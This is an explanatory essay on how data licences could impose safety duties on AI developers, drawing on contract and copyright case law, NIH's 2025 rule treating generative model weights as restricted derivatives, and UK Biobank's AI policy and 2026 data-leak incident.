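# Data licences as a way to impose safety obligations on AI developers

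## What a data licence can demand and what gives it force

A data licence is permission to use data on stated terms. Hospitals, research bodies, publishers and governments routinely issue such licences, sometimes under other names (data use agreement, material transfer agreement, permit), and the terms mostly cover privacy, payment and permitted uses. AI developers now want much of this data for training models. A data holder that can set privacy terms can in principle also set terms on the model, such as requiring the developer to test it before release or keep it away from certain users. Whether developers would accept and keep to such terms depends on what gives the licence force.

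Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Developers collect most of their text from the public web with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. But crawlers can't reach hospital scans and the diagnoses that followed them, biobank genome sequences, or government tax and benefit registers, and publishers keep a good part of their archives behind paywalls. For a medical or biological model, such restricted data may be the most useful there is. Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim (2022), in *Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing*, written for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, treat the need for data access as generally agreed. They also expect custom contracts to continue alongside any standard forms because the arrangements vary so much. A data holder that negotiates its own contract can therefore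 include unusual terms, as long as the developer accepts them.

### Where a holder's power comes from

Some data holders start with a legal right, such as copyright, which gives the owner of an original work the exclusive right to reproduce it, distribute it, perform or display it publicly, and make derivative works from it. Training involves copying, so a publisher can argue that a developer needs its permission, although fair use and similar exceptions may make permission unnecessary. Copyright does not cover bare facts, such as blood pressure readings or telephone numbers. EU law fills part of that gap with a separate database right, which lets anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of them.

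Data protection law gives rights to the people whom the data describes and puts duties on any organisation that handles it. Under this law, a hospital needs a lawful basis for passing on its patients' medical information, though it does not own that information. This requirement gives the hospital a reason to impose terms on recipients and a ground for refusing to share the information with them.

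A contract can restrict how data is used even where no such right exists. The standard American example is *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database of telephone listings from over 3,000 directories. It sold discs to consumers for about $150 under a licence that prohibited commercial use, and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online for less than ProCD's commercial price. The court was willing to assume that copyright did not protect the listings, but it enforced the licence because Zeidenberg had seen the terms on his screen and used the discs when he could have returned them.

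The EU's top court, the CJEU, reached a similar result in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a price comparison site and took flight data from Ryanair's website by automated means, after ticking a box to accept terms that prohibited this. The Dutch appeal court had found that Ryanair's data qualified for neither ordinary copyright nor the database right. The EU's database directive guarantees lawful users certain freedoms that no contract can remove, such as taking insubstantial parts of a public database for any purpose. The CJEU held that those guarantees apply only to databases that the directive protects, so EU law left Ryanair free to restrict use of its unprotected data by contract, subject to national law. Oddly, as PR Aviation pointed out, this gives a holder with no database right more contractual freedom than a holder with one. The court replied that the directive's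 protection is still valuable because it applies automatically, without a contract.

The remaining source of power is physical, since a holder can decline to hand over a copy. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and anyone who wants a return on producing it has to limit its spread. Health data bodies often limit it with a trusted research environment, a controlled computing platform where approved researchers analyse data without taking it away. Staff review files before they leave, a step known as an output check or airlock. A trained model is also a file, so the same check can stop its weights from leaving. This works without a court having to act. Once a copy of the data is on the developer's own machines,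 though, the holder must again rely on legal rights and the contract.

### Conditions and promises

Lawyers divide the terms of a copyright licence into conditions, which limit the permission, and covenants, which are promises. If a user breaks a condition, the use falls outside the licence and can infringe copyright, whereas a user who breaks a covenant keeps the permission and the copyright holder can claim only for breach of contract.

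The difference between a condition and a promise decided *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (Federal Circuit, 2008). Robert Jacobsen's group released its model-train software under an open-source licence that let anyone modify and distribute the code "provided that" they marked their changes and met certain other requirements. A commercial rival allegedly copied parts of the code into its own product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any account of the changes. The trial court treated the requirements as promises and refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit disagreed because "provided that" normally creates a condition under California contract law, so the copying could infringe copyright.

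This mattered a great deal to Jacobsen because his software was free. Contract damages generally compensate for actual loss, and both sides conceded at the hearing that there might be no way to calculate his. A hospital would have the same difficulty putting a figure on its loss if a developer promised to test a model and did not. Copyright law offers far more, including the infringer's profits or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work in the United States, along with injunctions and the seizure of infringing copies. The digital-rights group EFF adds that the winner of a copyright case can seek legal fees from the loser, while in contract cases each side normally pays its own.

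Even if a holder writes every safety term as a condition, not every breach will infringe copyright, under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Blizzard's terms for the online game World of Warcraft prohibited bots, programs that play on a person's behalf, and Blizzard argued that players who used one infringed its copyright. The court read the bot ban as a promise, since nothing in the terms made the licence depend on it. It added that breaching a true condition infringes only if the forbidden act touches one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. It used an example from an earlier case, in which a licence allows one copy of a book and forbids the reader to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe, but reading the last ten pages would only break the contract, because copyright gives nobody control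 over reading. The court reasoned that without this limit, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

A duty to test a finished model closely resembles the example of the last ten pages, because a developer that skips the test copies nothing by skipping it. A ban on releasing the weights may be easier to enforce if the model has memorised protected works, meaning that it stores them closely enough to reproduce them, because publishing the weights could then amount to distributing copies. A drafter could also allow the developer to copy the works for training only after it has filed a testing plan and booked a laboratory. Copying without the plan would then exceed the permission. A court might accept that, or it might see the same manoeuvre that worried the Ninth Circuit. Ambiguous wording does not help the holder, since courts prefer to read an unclear term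 as a promise.

In American law, most safety duties in a data licence would probably operate as contractual promises, and where the data consists of uncopyrightable facts they could hardly be anything else. The contract can still let the holder end access on breach, require the developer to delete its copies, or set a sum payable for each violation, although common-law courts refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which argues for licences that restrict harmful uses of AI, acknowledges that breach of contract and infringement are separate claims, and that the licensor has to discover the violation and bring either claim itself.

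### Whom the contract binds

The Seventh Circuit wrote in the telephone listings case that "a copyright is a right against the world," whereas a contract generally affects only the people who made it. In the court's example, the licence does not bind a stranger who finds one of ProCD's discs on the street, because the stranger never agreed to it. Copyright would still limit what the stranger could do with ProCD's search program, but the stranger could use the listings freely, assuming copyright did not protect them.

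A hospital might license scans to a developer under a contract that requires safety testing and prohibits using any model trained on them for insurance pricing. The developer might then post the model's weights online, where an insurer downloads them and uses them to price policies. The hospital could sue the developer if posting the weights broke the contract, but it would have no contract claim against the insurer, because the insurer signed nothing.

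Data holders can extend their terms down the chain by requiring each recipient to impose them on the next, but this works only as long as everyone does so. Rights that exist outside the contract can reach further. A copyright owner can pursue downstream infringers with whom it has no agreement, as the Ninth Circuit noted, and the EU database right likewise needs no prior contract. Data protection duties apply to whoever receives the personal data. But these rights and duties cover copying, extraction and privacy. None requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, so such a duty passes from one company to the next only by agreement.

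### The kinds of term

The sample clauses below are illustrations, not quotations from real contracts.

| Kind of term | What it governs | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection term | How the recipient handles the data | "The recipient shall encrypt the records and shall not attempt to identify any person in them." |
| Use restriction | Purposes for the data, or for a model trained on it | "The recipient shall not use the data, or any model trained on it, to set insurance premiums." |
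| Release restriction | Sharing, exporting or keeping the model | "The recipient shall not transfer or publish the weights of a model trained on the data without the holder's written consent." |
| Audit right | The holder's ability to check on the recipient | "On ten days' notice the holder may inspect the systems and logs that show how the recipient uses, stores and deletes the data." |
| Safety duty | The model itself | "Before releasing a model trained on the data, the recipient shall commission independent tests for dangerous capabilities and send the holder the results." |

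Ryanair's ban on commercial screen scraping was a use restriction on data. Contractor and colleagues want to extend such restrictions to models and code, so that someone releasing an image model could, for instance, rule out mass surveillance. They also mention an early proposal similar to the safety duty, licence terms for robots that would require privacy-protecting defaults and a kill switch. Community groups can write such terms too. In *Terms of Care* (2026), three disability advocacy organisations worked through a modular licence for sharing images with AI developers. They chose clauses on attribution, permitted uses, restrictions and safeguarding, and each group wanted something different.

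A clause that protects privacy can also serve safety. A hospital may forbid publication of a model's weights because the model could have memorised patient records, and this also prevents the public from downloading a potentially dangerous model. But only a safety duty requires a developer to test what the model can do. Without one, the developer could encrypt every record, stay within the permitted purposes, obtain consent before release and open its logs to inspectors without running any such tests.

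### When a developer signs and when it complies

A data holder's power over a developer is a form of data leverage, which *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines as the power that comes from computing technologies' dependence on data that people generate. The paper describes three "levers", with the general public in mind rather than hospitals: data strikes (withholding or deleting data), data poisoning (supplying harmful data) and giving data to a competitor. An institution that refuses a licence is in effect running a data strike, so the paper's test of a strike also applies to it, which is whether the missing data noticeably harms the system. Often it does not, because extra data tends to bring diminishing returns, and a developer that already has a great deal of similar material will barely notice one more holder's refusal.

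For a licence, this comes down to the value of the data over the next best source. Call that value V, the fee F and the cost of complying with the terms C. A developer that means to keep its word signs if

V > F + C.

A data holder's leverage depends on the developer's next best source. If two hospitals hold equally good collections of scans, neither has much leverage alone, even over a developer that badly needs one, because the developer can go to the other. Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose that producers of information bargain collectively, through trusted intermediaries, over matters including pay, limits on downstream applications and reporting duties. They regard antitrust law as perhaps the most basic obstacle, since rivals that agree on terms can look like a cartel, and they ask regulators for a safe harbour.

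There is a little evidence on V. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.5 billion weights on a large web collection, with and without pages from sites that had opted out of crawling. Respecting the opt-outs removed about 8% of the training text. The average score on ten general benchmarks hardly changed, from 42.5 with those pages to 42.8 without them. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers gave 42.6. The researchers attribute this to other sites republishing the news or carrying the same facts. This weakens a news publisher's leverage, at least over general knowledge.

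The result was different for medical material. After a long training run, adding opted-out medical pages back in the final phase raised the score on a set of biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run, the biomedical score did not improve. The models were small, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gaps grow with model size. The medical pages also came from the public web. Patient records have no republished copies that a developer could use instead, so a hospital's V could well be larger than this experiment suggests, though it cannot show by how much.

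Signing is only half of it. Once the developer has the data, it can keep the safety terms or ignore them. Let p be the chance that the holder detects a breach, L the developer's loss if that happens, and S what the developer saves by cheating. A developer that looks only at the money complies if

p × L > S.

In an invented example, the data is worth 5 million more to the developer than the next best source. The fee is 2 million and the required safety testing costs 1 million, so the developer signs and gains 2 million. But if the holder has a 5% chance of finding out whether the tests took place, and detection would cost the developer 10 million, the expected loss from cheating is 0.5 million. The developer therefore skips the tests, because doing so saves 1 million.

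Testing becomes the cheaper course only when the chance of detection exceeds S divided by L, which here is 1 million over 10 million, or 10%. Alternatively, the holder could leave detection at 5% and raise the loss above 20 million, if a court would enforce that. The data's value at signing, V, does not affect the calculation, because a developer that already has its copy gains nothing more from it by complying.

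Renewable access increases what a developer loses if it is caught. Suppose the developer needs fresh data every year, and detection would also cut it off from future deliveries worth another 12 million to it. The loss on detection rises to 22 million and the break-even chance of detection falls to about 4.5%, so the same 5% chance is now enough to make a breach unprofitable. This is a good reason to supply data in instalments, or keep it on the holder's own platform, rather than send everything at once.

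The fee also limits the safety terms, because both come out of the same 5 million. If the fee is 2 million, the holder can ask for up to 3 million of testing before an honest developer walks away. A public body that charges nothing could ask for up to 5 million. A publisher that wants the highest fee it can get has little room to ask for testing.

Costly terms with weak detection can also deter developers that would comply, while those that plan to cheat still sign. Suppose stricter terms raise the testing cost in the original example to 4 million and nothing else changes. An honest developer would then pay 6 million for data worth 5 million, so it declines. A developer that plans to cheat expects to pay only the 2 million fee plus 0.5 million in expected losses, so it signs.

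Real companies also weigh other things. They may lose customers or staff in a scandal, which belongs in L, and some would run the tests anyway, in which case the clause changes nothing. But the chance of detection still matters, and there is reason to think it is often low. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that data is hard to police because people can copy it easily, and that training data is the subject on which developers disclose least. Large training runs leave traces in the computing power they use, but these show only that somebody trained a model, not what went into it. *Terms of Care* reaches a similar view from the community side, that a licence cannot guarantee appropriate use without monitoring and enforcement.

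How easily the data holder can detect a breach also depends on the term. If a developer publishes weights that it promised to keep private, anyone can see them, though the holder may still have to prove that its data went into the model. A skipped safety test leaves no visible trace, but the holder can require the developer to deliver the test report before release, so that it will notice if the report never arrives. The holder then needs staff who can tell a serious test from a token one, and a hospital's data office may not have any.

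## US genomic data: conditions that reach the trained model

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's medical research agency, already restricts the release of trained models. Since March 2025, researchers who train a generative model (one that produces new text, images or sequences) on NIH's restricted human genomic data may share the model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved. They must also give it up when the project closes. NIH imposed these conditions through its existing standard agreement, which already restricted data derived from the genomes. The agency announced that a trained model counts as derived data.

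### How researchers get the data

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed NIH's genomic repositories in *Human Genomic Data* (2025). GAO counted 28 repositories that hold de-identified data on individuals, and access to 21 of them is restricted. NIH restricts access when participants consented only to certain research, when the data could reveal something stigmatising, or when someone might be able to identify the participant.

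A senior researcher applies by filing a data access request, which names the people who will use the data and describes the project in one or two paragraphs. An official who can legally bind the institution also signs it. The request then goes to one of NIH's 19 data access committees of agency staff. The committee checks that the project fits the consent that participants gave, which may rule out for-profit research, and considers whether the work could lead to discrimination against a group. GAO reports about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023, or nearly 2,500 per committee, and an approval rate of around 78%. NIH has since barred institutions in China, Russia and four other "countries of concern".

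Researchers and their institutions must also accept NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement, which lets them use the data only for the approved project and for one year at a time. Collaborators at other institutions must make their own requests. Users may not try to identify anyone in the data. They may not share the data or any "Data Derivatives" with anyone outside the approved request without NIH's written agreement, and they may never sell either. When the project ends, they must destroy every copy, including derivatives, except that the institution may keep encrypted copies of the minimum it needs to meet record-keeping rules or support published results.

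The agreement also holds users to NIH's security rules, which became stricter in January 2025 and now require institutions to meet a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies counts 110 controls in that standard, on top of formal security plans and regular assessments. Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at UC San Diego, objects in the same collection that the standard is meant for government information that may bear on national security, whereas most of NIH's restricted datasets are de-identified research records.

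### What the March 2025 notice does

NIH announced the rule on models in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). In this short notice, NIH first reminds researchers that the ban on sharing data and derivatives also applies to AI work, and that entering controlled data into a public AI tool breaks the agreement because it gives the data to a third party that NIH has not approved.

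The agreement for MIMIC, a collection of hospital records that researchers obtain through the PhysioNet platform, also bars users from passing the data to outside AI services. A ban like this is hard to police because the data holder cannot see what a researcher pastes into a chatbot. The data holder has to rely on the researcher's honesty and on whatever controls the university has on its own network.

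The notice newly states that NIH "considers" generative models, including their parameters (the weights), to be Data Derivatives. The agreement's definition gives as examples single-letter DNA variants and imputed datasets, in which software has estimated the missing parts of people's genetic readings. A file of weights doesn't look much like either, but the definition also covers any data that NIH explicitly designates as a derivative, so the agency could add models by publishing a notice. A data holder whose contract had a closed list would probably have had to ask every user to agree to an amendment.

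Researchers may keep training generative models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. The notice does not repeat the exception for record-keeping copies. Researchers can ask to renew an expiring project to keep using the model, so they must destroy it only if they let the project end or NIH declines to renew it.

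The notice also seems to rule out selling such a model, since the agreement forbids the sale of derivatives "at any point in time for any purpose". This is in tension with another clause, which says NIH does not restrict commercial products that result from knowledge gained in the research. Presumably a company could sell a diagnostic test based on what it learned from its model, but not the model itself.

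The notice is loosely drafted in places. According to one sentence, sharing, retaining or training a generative model on this data "may risk" disclosing it and "thus, violates" the non-transfer clause. Taken literally, that would ban training, which the notice allows a few lines later. The notice also doesn't define "generative", so a researcher whose model predicts disease risk from a genome has to guess whether the rule applies. The notice mentions "developers" too. NIH's developer terms cover people who build or maintain NIH repositories on federally funded projects, not AI companies in general, as the university association COGR explains in its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025).

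Everyone who lawfully receives a model under NIH's rule has an agreement directly with NIH, unlike the insurer in the hospital example. But if an approved user posts the weights online, a stranger who downloads them has no obligation to NIH under the agreement. A federal statute also supports part of the restriction by forbidding approved users to disclose identifiable, sensitive information about participants to people unconnected with the research. The statute would matter for a model only if such information could be recovered from it.

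### The reasoning from memorisation

NIH explained its concern two months later, in *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). Anyone who received the weights might extract genomes that the model had memorised. An attacker who couldn't recover a genome might still use a membership inference attack to find out whether the training data included a particular person. If everyone in the dataset had the same illness, a positive result would disclose that person's diagnosis.

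Removing names offers limited protection because a genome can itself identify someone. GAO cites a 2018 projection that, for people of European descent, 60% of searches on a person's genome in large public repositories could find a third cousin or closer relative. Combined with details like age and sex, a match could identify the individual.

This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that any particular genomic model leaks. NIH wrote that generative tools "may" memorise and leak data, and the research it listed mostly concerns language models and medical AI in general. Developers can test a model for memorised training data, but the notice does not exempt a model that passes. NIH seems to have regarded the rule as a stopgap. It described model sharing as "temporarily paused", asked which privacy techniques might reduce the risk, and promised guidance on how researchers could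 keep and share models. The comment period closed in July 2025, and NIH has since posted the responses in its archive of *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*.

### What NIH has decided since

NIH does not appear to have issued that guidance by early December 2026. The temporary pause has therefore lasted about 20 months.

In December 2025, NIH did propose a broader policy on restricted data. The draft would require controlled access for eleven types of human data, including genomes, protein measurements, personal health data and images of the face or head. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed to it and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement provided for open sharing. The draft's requirements do not mention generative AI. NIH does not seem to have finalised this policy either.

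One proposal in the draft, on imputation servers, could still be useful for models. These servers estimate the missing parts of a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel built from many other people's genomes. On an existing NIH-funded server, researchers upload their data and receive encrypted results without ever getting a copy of the panel, and the server deletes the data after seven days. NIH asked whether approved users should be able to run their own servers, provided that they guard against attacks specific to such servers and meet NIH's security rules, and that a federal agency funds or operates the server. A generative model could work in much the same way, with the weights staying on a secure server and outside researchers sending it queries, though it could still leak training data through its answers.

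The draft drew 142 published comments. The Association of American Medical Colleges asked NIH to reconsider covering derivative datasets that pose little or no security risk, and to restrict them only where someone has identified a risk. Applying that principle to models would reverse the current rule, because NIH would need some evidence that a model leaks data before restricting it. The Association also warned that compliant repositories are scarce and expensive, and that some institutions would need several years to rebuild their systems. The behavioural and brain science federation objected that the draft would require the same security for someone's height and weight as for their contact details. It expects the cost to hurt smaller colleges most.

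The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members work on health data systems, similarly argued for rules based on risk in its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026). It also wants NIH policy to explicitly support secure AI development. In particular, it asked whether NIH would accept data enclaves (another name for trusted research environments) and federated analysis, which runs the computation at each institution so that the records stay there. These questions probably matter more to an AI developer than the list of data types, because the answers determine where training can take place.

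### What happened to people who broke the terms

dbGaP, NIH's best-known repository, holds genetic data alongside information on traits and health. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes each of 38 cases from 2007 to July 2018. Seven arose while researchers were submitting data to NIH. In one of those, the submission included 77 participants who had not consented to broad sharing. About a dozen more cases were NIH's own mistakes. In one, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. In most of the cases where NIH was at fault, it asked those who had downloaded the files to destroy them, along with any analyses, and confirmed that they had.

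NIH suspended the user's access for a fixed period in 14 cases. The table lists all 14 and two breaches that NIH handled without a suspension.

| What the user did | Cases | NIH's response |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed unencrypted data to other approved users | 1 | One-month suspension |
| Put data on a cloud platform when the rules did not allow it | 1 | Two-month suspension |
| Did research outside the approved request | 5 | Three-month suspension each |
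| Posted participants' attribute information on a public website | 1 | Three-month suspension |
| Did research outside the request that also broke the dataset's own limits | 2 | Six-month suspension each |
| Put data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it | 1 | Six-month suspension |
| Published or presented results before an embargo ended | 3 | Six-month suspension each, and destruction of the data |
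| Gave data to a journal's editorial staff | 1 | Journal and reviewers destroyed the data |
| Moved institution and downloaded data without a new request | 1 | Destruction of the data, and a warning |

NIH imposed no fines in these cases, and the suspended users could apply again afterwards. The relative lengths of the suspensions are a little strange. NIH suspended a researcher for six months for publishing before an embargo ended, twice as long as for posting participants' information on a public website, although it acknowledges in *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* that embargo breaches do not affect the protection of participants.

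The data on that statistics page still end in July 2018. The page reports the 38 violations as 0.1% of 42,292 approved requests. This rate counts only violations known to NIH and includes the agency's own errors, so it is a poor guide to how often users broke the terms.

The best source for the following years is GAO, to which NIH reported 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite the NIH database in a publication, which GAO does not regard as a data management or security problem. Seven involved research outside the approved request, and another seven were security breaches, such as compromised servers. In three cases, unapproved people gained access to the data. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, such as a suspension or a compulsory plan to fix the problem, and none in 21. Another two cases came to light through an NIH error, and nine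 were still under investigation in September 2024. GAO does not give the penalty for each case, but it reports that NIH often imposed none when researchers had noticed the violation themselves and corrected it quickly, which gives researchers a reason to report their own violations.

### What NIH can and cannot see

NIH learned of these violations from researchers' annual renewal and close-out reports, from researchers who reported themselves, and from whistleblowers. It did not proactively audit whether users encrypted the data or locked up their servers. Officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because of the volume of research. GAO concluded that NIH might be missing violations that nobody reports.

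The same gap applies to models. A researcher who closes a project, certifies that the data has been deleted and keeps a copy of the weights on a private drive would probably go undetected by all three channels unless a colleague reported it. None of the 38 published cases concerned a trained model, and GAO's figures end ten months before the notice, so neither record can show whether NIH enforces its rule on models.

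Monitoring has improved since then. In September 2025 NIH issued security and operating standards for its controlled-access repositories, which had to comply fully from 25 February 2026. According to GAO, the standards require repositories to keep logs, carry out audits and verify the identity of researchers and institutions. GAO now counts its recommendation on monitoring as implemented. A repository's log can show who downloaded a dataset and when, but it is unlikely to show what models the researcher later trained on a university's own machines, or who received them.

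Keeping the data on a platform NIH controls would help more. All of Us, an NIH programme that gathers health and genetic data from over a million people, makes researchers work inside its cloud platform. It runs random audits, and the platform raises an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. Even so, in *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, the inspector general of NIH's parent department recommended tighter limits on access to All of Us's detailed participant data, and NIH agreed.

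Deterrence also depends on what a violator stands to lose. A company that has finished training its model has little to lose from a six-month suspension. On paper, NIH can also cut off access to all its controlled genomic data at any time, and repeated violations can lead to measures against the institution. For researchers with NIH funding, compliance with the genomic data policy is also a condition of the grant. A university that depends on NIH grants therefore has far more reason to be careful than an AI company that has none.

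### Whether any term is a safety duty

None of these terms requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or build in safeguards against misuse. The non-transfer and destruction clauses are release restrictions meant to protect the participants. The agreement also forbids users to generate facial images or similar representations that would make participants easy to identify. This use restriction applies to a model's outputs, but it also serves to protect privacy.

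The clause closest to a safety duty requires users to tell NIH within 24 hours if they become aware that their research has significant potential to harm participants, their families, the groups they belong to or US national security. NIH added this requirement for people who access data from 25 January 2025 onwards, and the corresponding clause for earlier users lacks it. The duty covers the research as a whole, so it would presumably include a dangerous model that the research produced. But it applies only once users are aware of the danger, so a team that never tests its model may never learn of anything it has to report.

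NIH could go further under its existing powers. It can reject a request, ask for revisions or end a project if it sees significant potential for harm, or for any other reason at its discretion. A committee could therefore ask for a testing plan before it approves training a powerful biological model, though with nearly 2,500 requests a year it might not have time to judge the plan properly.

Keeping weights among approved users may still prevent some misuse. US intelligence officials have warned that foreign states could use genomic data to help develop new biological weapons, although NIH told GAO that scientists still debate some of these scenarios. But the restriction depends on where the training data came from, not on what the model can do. Even a harmless model must be deleted when the project closes if it was trained on controlled human genomes. The notice does not cover models trained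 only on sequences from GenBank, NIH's open database of DNA and RNA from humans and other organisms, even if they are dangerous.

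## UK Biobank: a contract with audit rights, and data put up for sale

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. The volunteers answered questions about their health and lifestyle, gave biological samples and allowed UK Biobank to follow their health records. Researchers in universities and companies worldwide can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used it (Rocher and Morley, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, 2026).

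Every institution that receives UK Biobank's data signs a contract that includes an audit right. But UK Biobank learned only through an anonymous email in April 2026 that people were offering its participants' records for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

### What recipients agree to

The contract is a standard three-year Material Transfer Agreement, and UK Biobank does not negotiate its terms. UK Biobank (2026) summarised them in the report of an Oversight Committee that it set up after finding the listings. An institution may use the data only for its approved project. It may not sell or sub-license the data, or pass it to anyone unauthorised. It must publish its findings, return its results for other researchers to use, and delete the participants' data when the project ends. UK Biobank may audit the deletion.

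In practice, UK Biobank has relied mostly on what institutions tell it. Each institution files an annual report confirming that it is complying with the agreement and that everyone with access is registered. UK Biobank also compares publications and patents with the approved project, and checks their authors against the list of registered researchers. These checks might expose a team that publishes on an unapproved subject, but not someone who copies the data and publishes nothing.

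### What the AI policy requires

UK Biobank's guidance note *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* explains how the agreement applies to models trained on participant-level data (records of individual people). The researcher owns the model's architecture (its design) and may license it to others. The researcher also owns the weights but must return them to UK Biobank, which can then offer them to other researchers in the usual way.

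Researchers may share the trained model, weights included, with third parties on whatever terms they think reasonable. But first they must determine whether it could do any of the following:

- reproduce participants' records, in whole or in part
- generate equivalent records, whether real or synthetic
- otherwise give its users something comparable to working with the records themselves

If any of these is possible, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as giving direct access to the data, which the agreement forbids.

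This covers more than memorisation. A researcher who trains a model to invent realistic patient records may not share the model, even if none of the invented patients matches a real one, because synthetic records count too. A model that reads a heart scan and returns a risk score could probably be shared, unless someone could extract records from it. NIH's rule is stricter because it restricts every generative model, whether or not the model could leak records.

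Researchers also may not put participant-level data into a publicly available generative model, or enable anyone else to do so, even inadvertently. UK Biobank gives the example of posting data on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, presumably because an AI developer's crawler could collect it there.

The sharing test is the closest thing in these terms to a safety duty, because researchers must assess the finished model before they release it. But the test covers only privacy, and researchers carry it out themselves. The policy specifies no method and does not require them to send UK Biobank the result.

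On AI safety more generally, UK Biobank only "strongly encourages" researchers to follow prevailing standards, such as the UK government's principles on safety, security and robustness, fairness, and transparency. A researcher who ignored these would probably not be in breach. UK Biobank could make this a safety duty by requiring the result of a named test before anyone shares a model. It gives every institution the same non-negotiable contract, so it could add that clause to new agreements, although some institutions might then decide not to sign.

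### How the records left the platform

Until 2024, most approved researchers downloaded the data to their own machines. UK Biobank had opened a cloud platform to all researchers in 2021, mainly because genome sequences were too large to download, and in mid-2024 it made the platform the only way for nearly all researchers to access the data. The platform blocked downloads of UK Biobank's original files. But researchers still needed to download their own results, such as summary statistics for a paper, and UK Biobank did not check these files before they left the platform. Although the rules prohibited it, a user could alter a table of records, save it as a result and download it.

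On 14 April 2026, an unnamed researcher, presumably based in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned marketplace where individuals sell to each other. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one of those described data on all 500,000. The Oversight Committee believes that the data in all three listings left the platform in the way described above.

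Staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots from the first seller and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there reported that a postgraduate researcher who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had done much the same through a registered researcher's account.

In the remaining case, identifiers in the seller's screenshot matched a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital was running with the China-Japan Union Hospital. Chao-Yang's lead researcher then contacted the seller and examined the dataset on offer, which matched a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. The Committee had no clear explanation for the discrepancy.

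UK Biobank banned Second Xiangya, Tongji and the two hospitals in the Chao-Yang project, but it may reconsider the Chao-Yang hospitals' bans when its investigation ends. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. On 23 April, UK Biobank closed the platform to all users. *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026) explains that the government had asked for the platform to be closed until UK Biobank had a technical way to prevent such downloads.

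UK Biobank could trace the data because it can match the identifiers in a leaked table to the project that received them. Even a screenshot may be enough to show whose copy leaked. This method would probably help much less with a trained model, because a file of weights has no column of identifiers.

None of UK Biobank's controls flagged the listings, although it already paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web for its data. An independent risk expert advising the Committee concluded that UK Biobank might not have found out about them without the email. Even then, UK Biobank relied heavily on what the hospitals told it, which it had little opportunity to verify.

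The penalties also fell mainly on the wrong party. A ban from all future access harms a research hospital far more than NIH's suspensions of a few months, and should give it reason to control its logins, but a temporary employee has little reason to care about the hospital's access next year. Neither of the two people whom the hospitals blamed was registered with UK Biobank. Its contract was with the institutions and did not bind them, though a statute can. On 29 April, criminal investigators at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked UK Biobank for information to establish whether a third party had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data unlawfully.

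An output check would probably have stopped these exports, but it doesn't prevent people from sharing logins. A letter in *Nature*, *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, argues that remote access cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users and calls for real-time auditing backed by legal accountability and sanctions. Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that audit logs need an institution accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. UK Biobank's platform kept logs, but UK Biobank began working through them only after the incident. The log archive goes back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

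### Copies that nobody has confirmed deleting

Far more data had already left UK Biobank with its permission. Between 2012 and mid-2024, it let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download participants' data, and it relied on the agreement to get the copies deleted. The Oversight Committee's report gives several figures on compliance and the cost of checking it, but they measure different things.

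| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 1,500 institutions | Institutions that could download data under their agreements before the August 2024 change |
| About 700 institutions | Institutions whose agreements have expired and that have not confirmed deletion |
| About 200 institutions | Institutions with exemptions from the 2024 ban on downloads |
| About 1,200 projects | Projects that still held downloaded data in April 2026 and are due to end by April 2027 |
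| 80 or more staff | Full-time staff that UK Biobank estimates it would need to check all outputs by hand |

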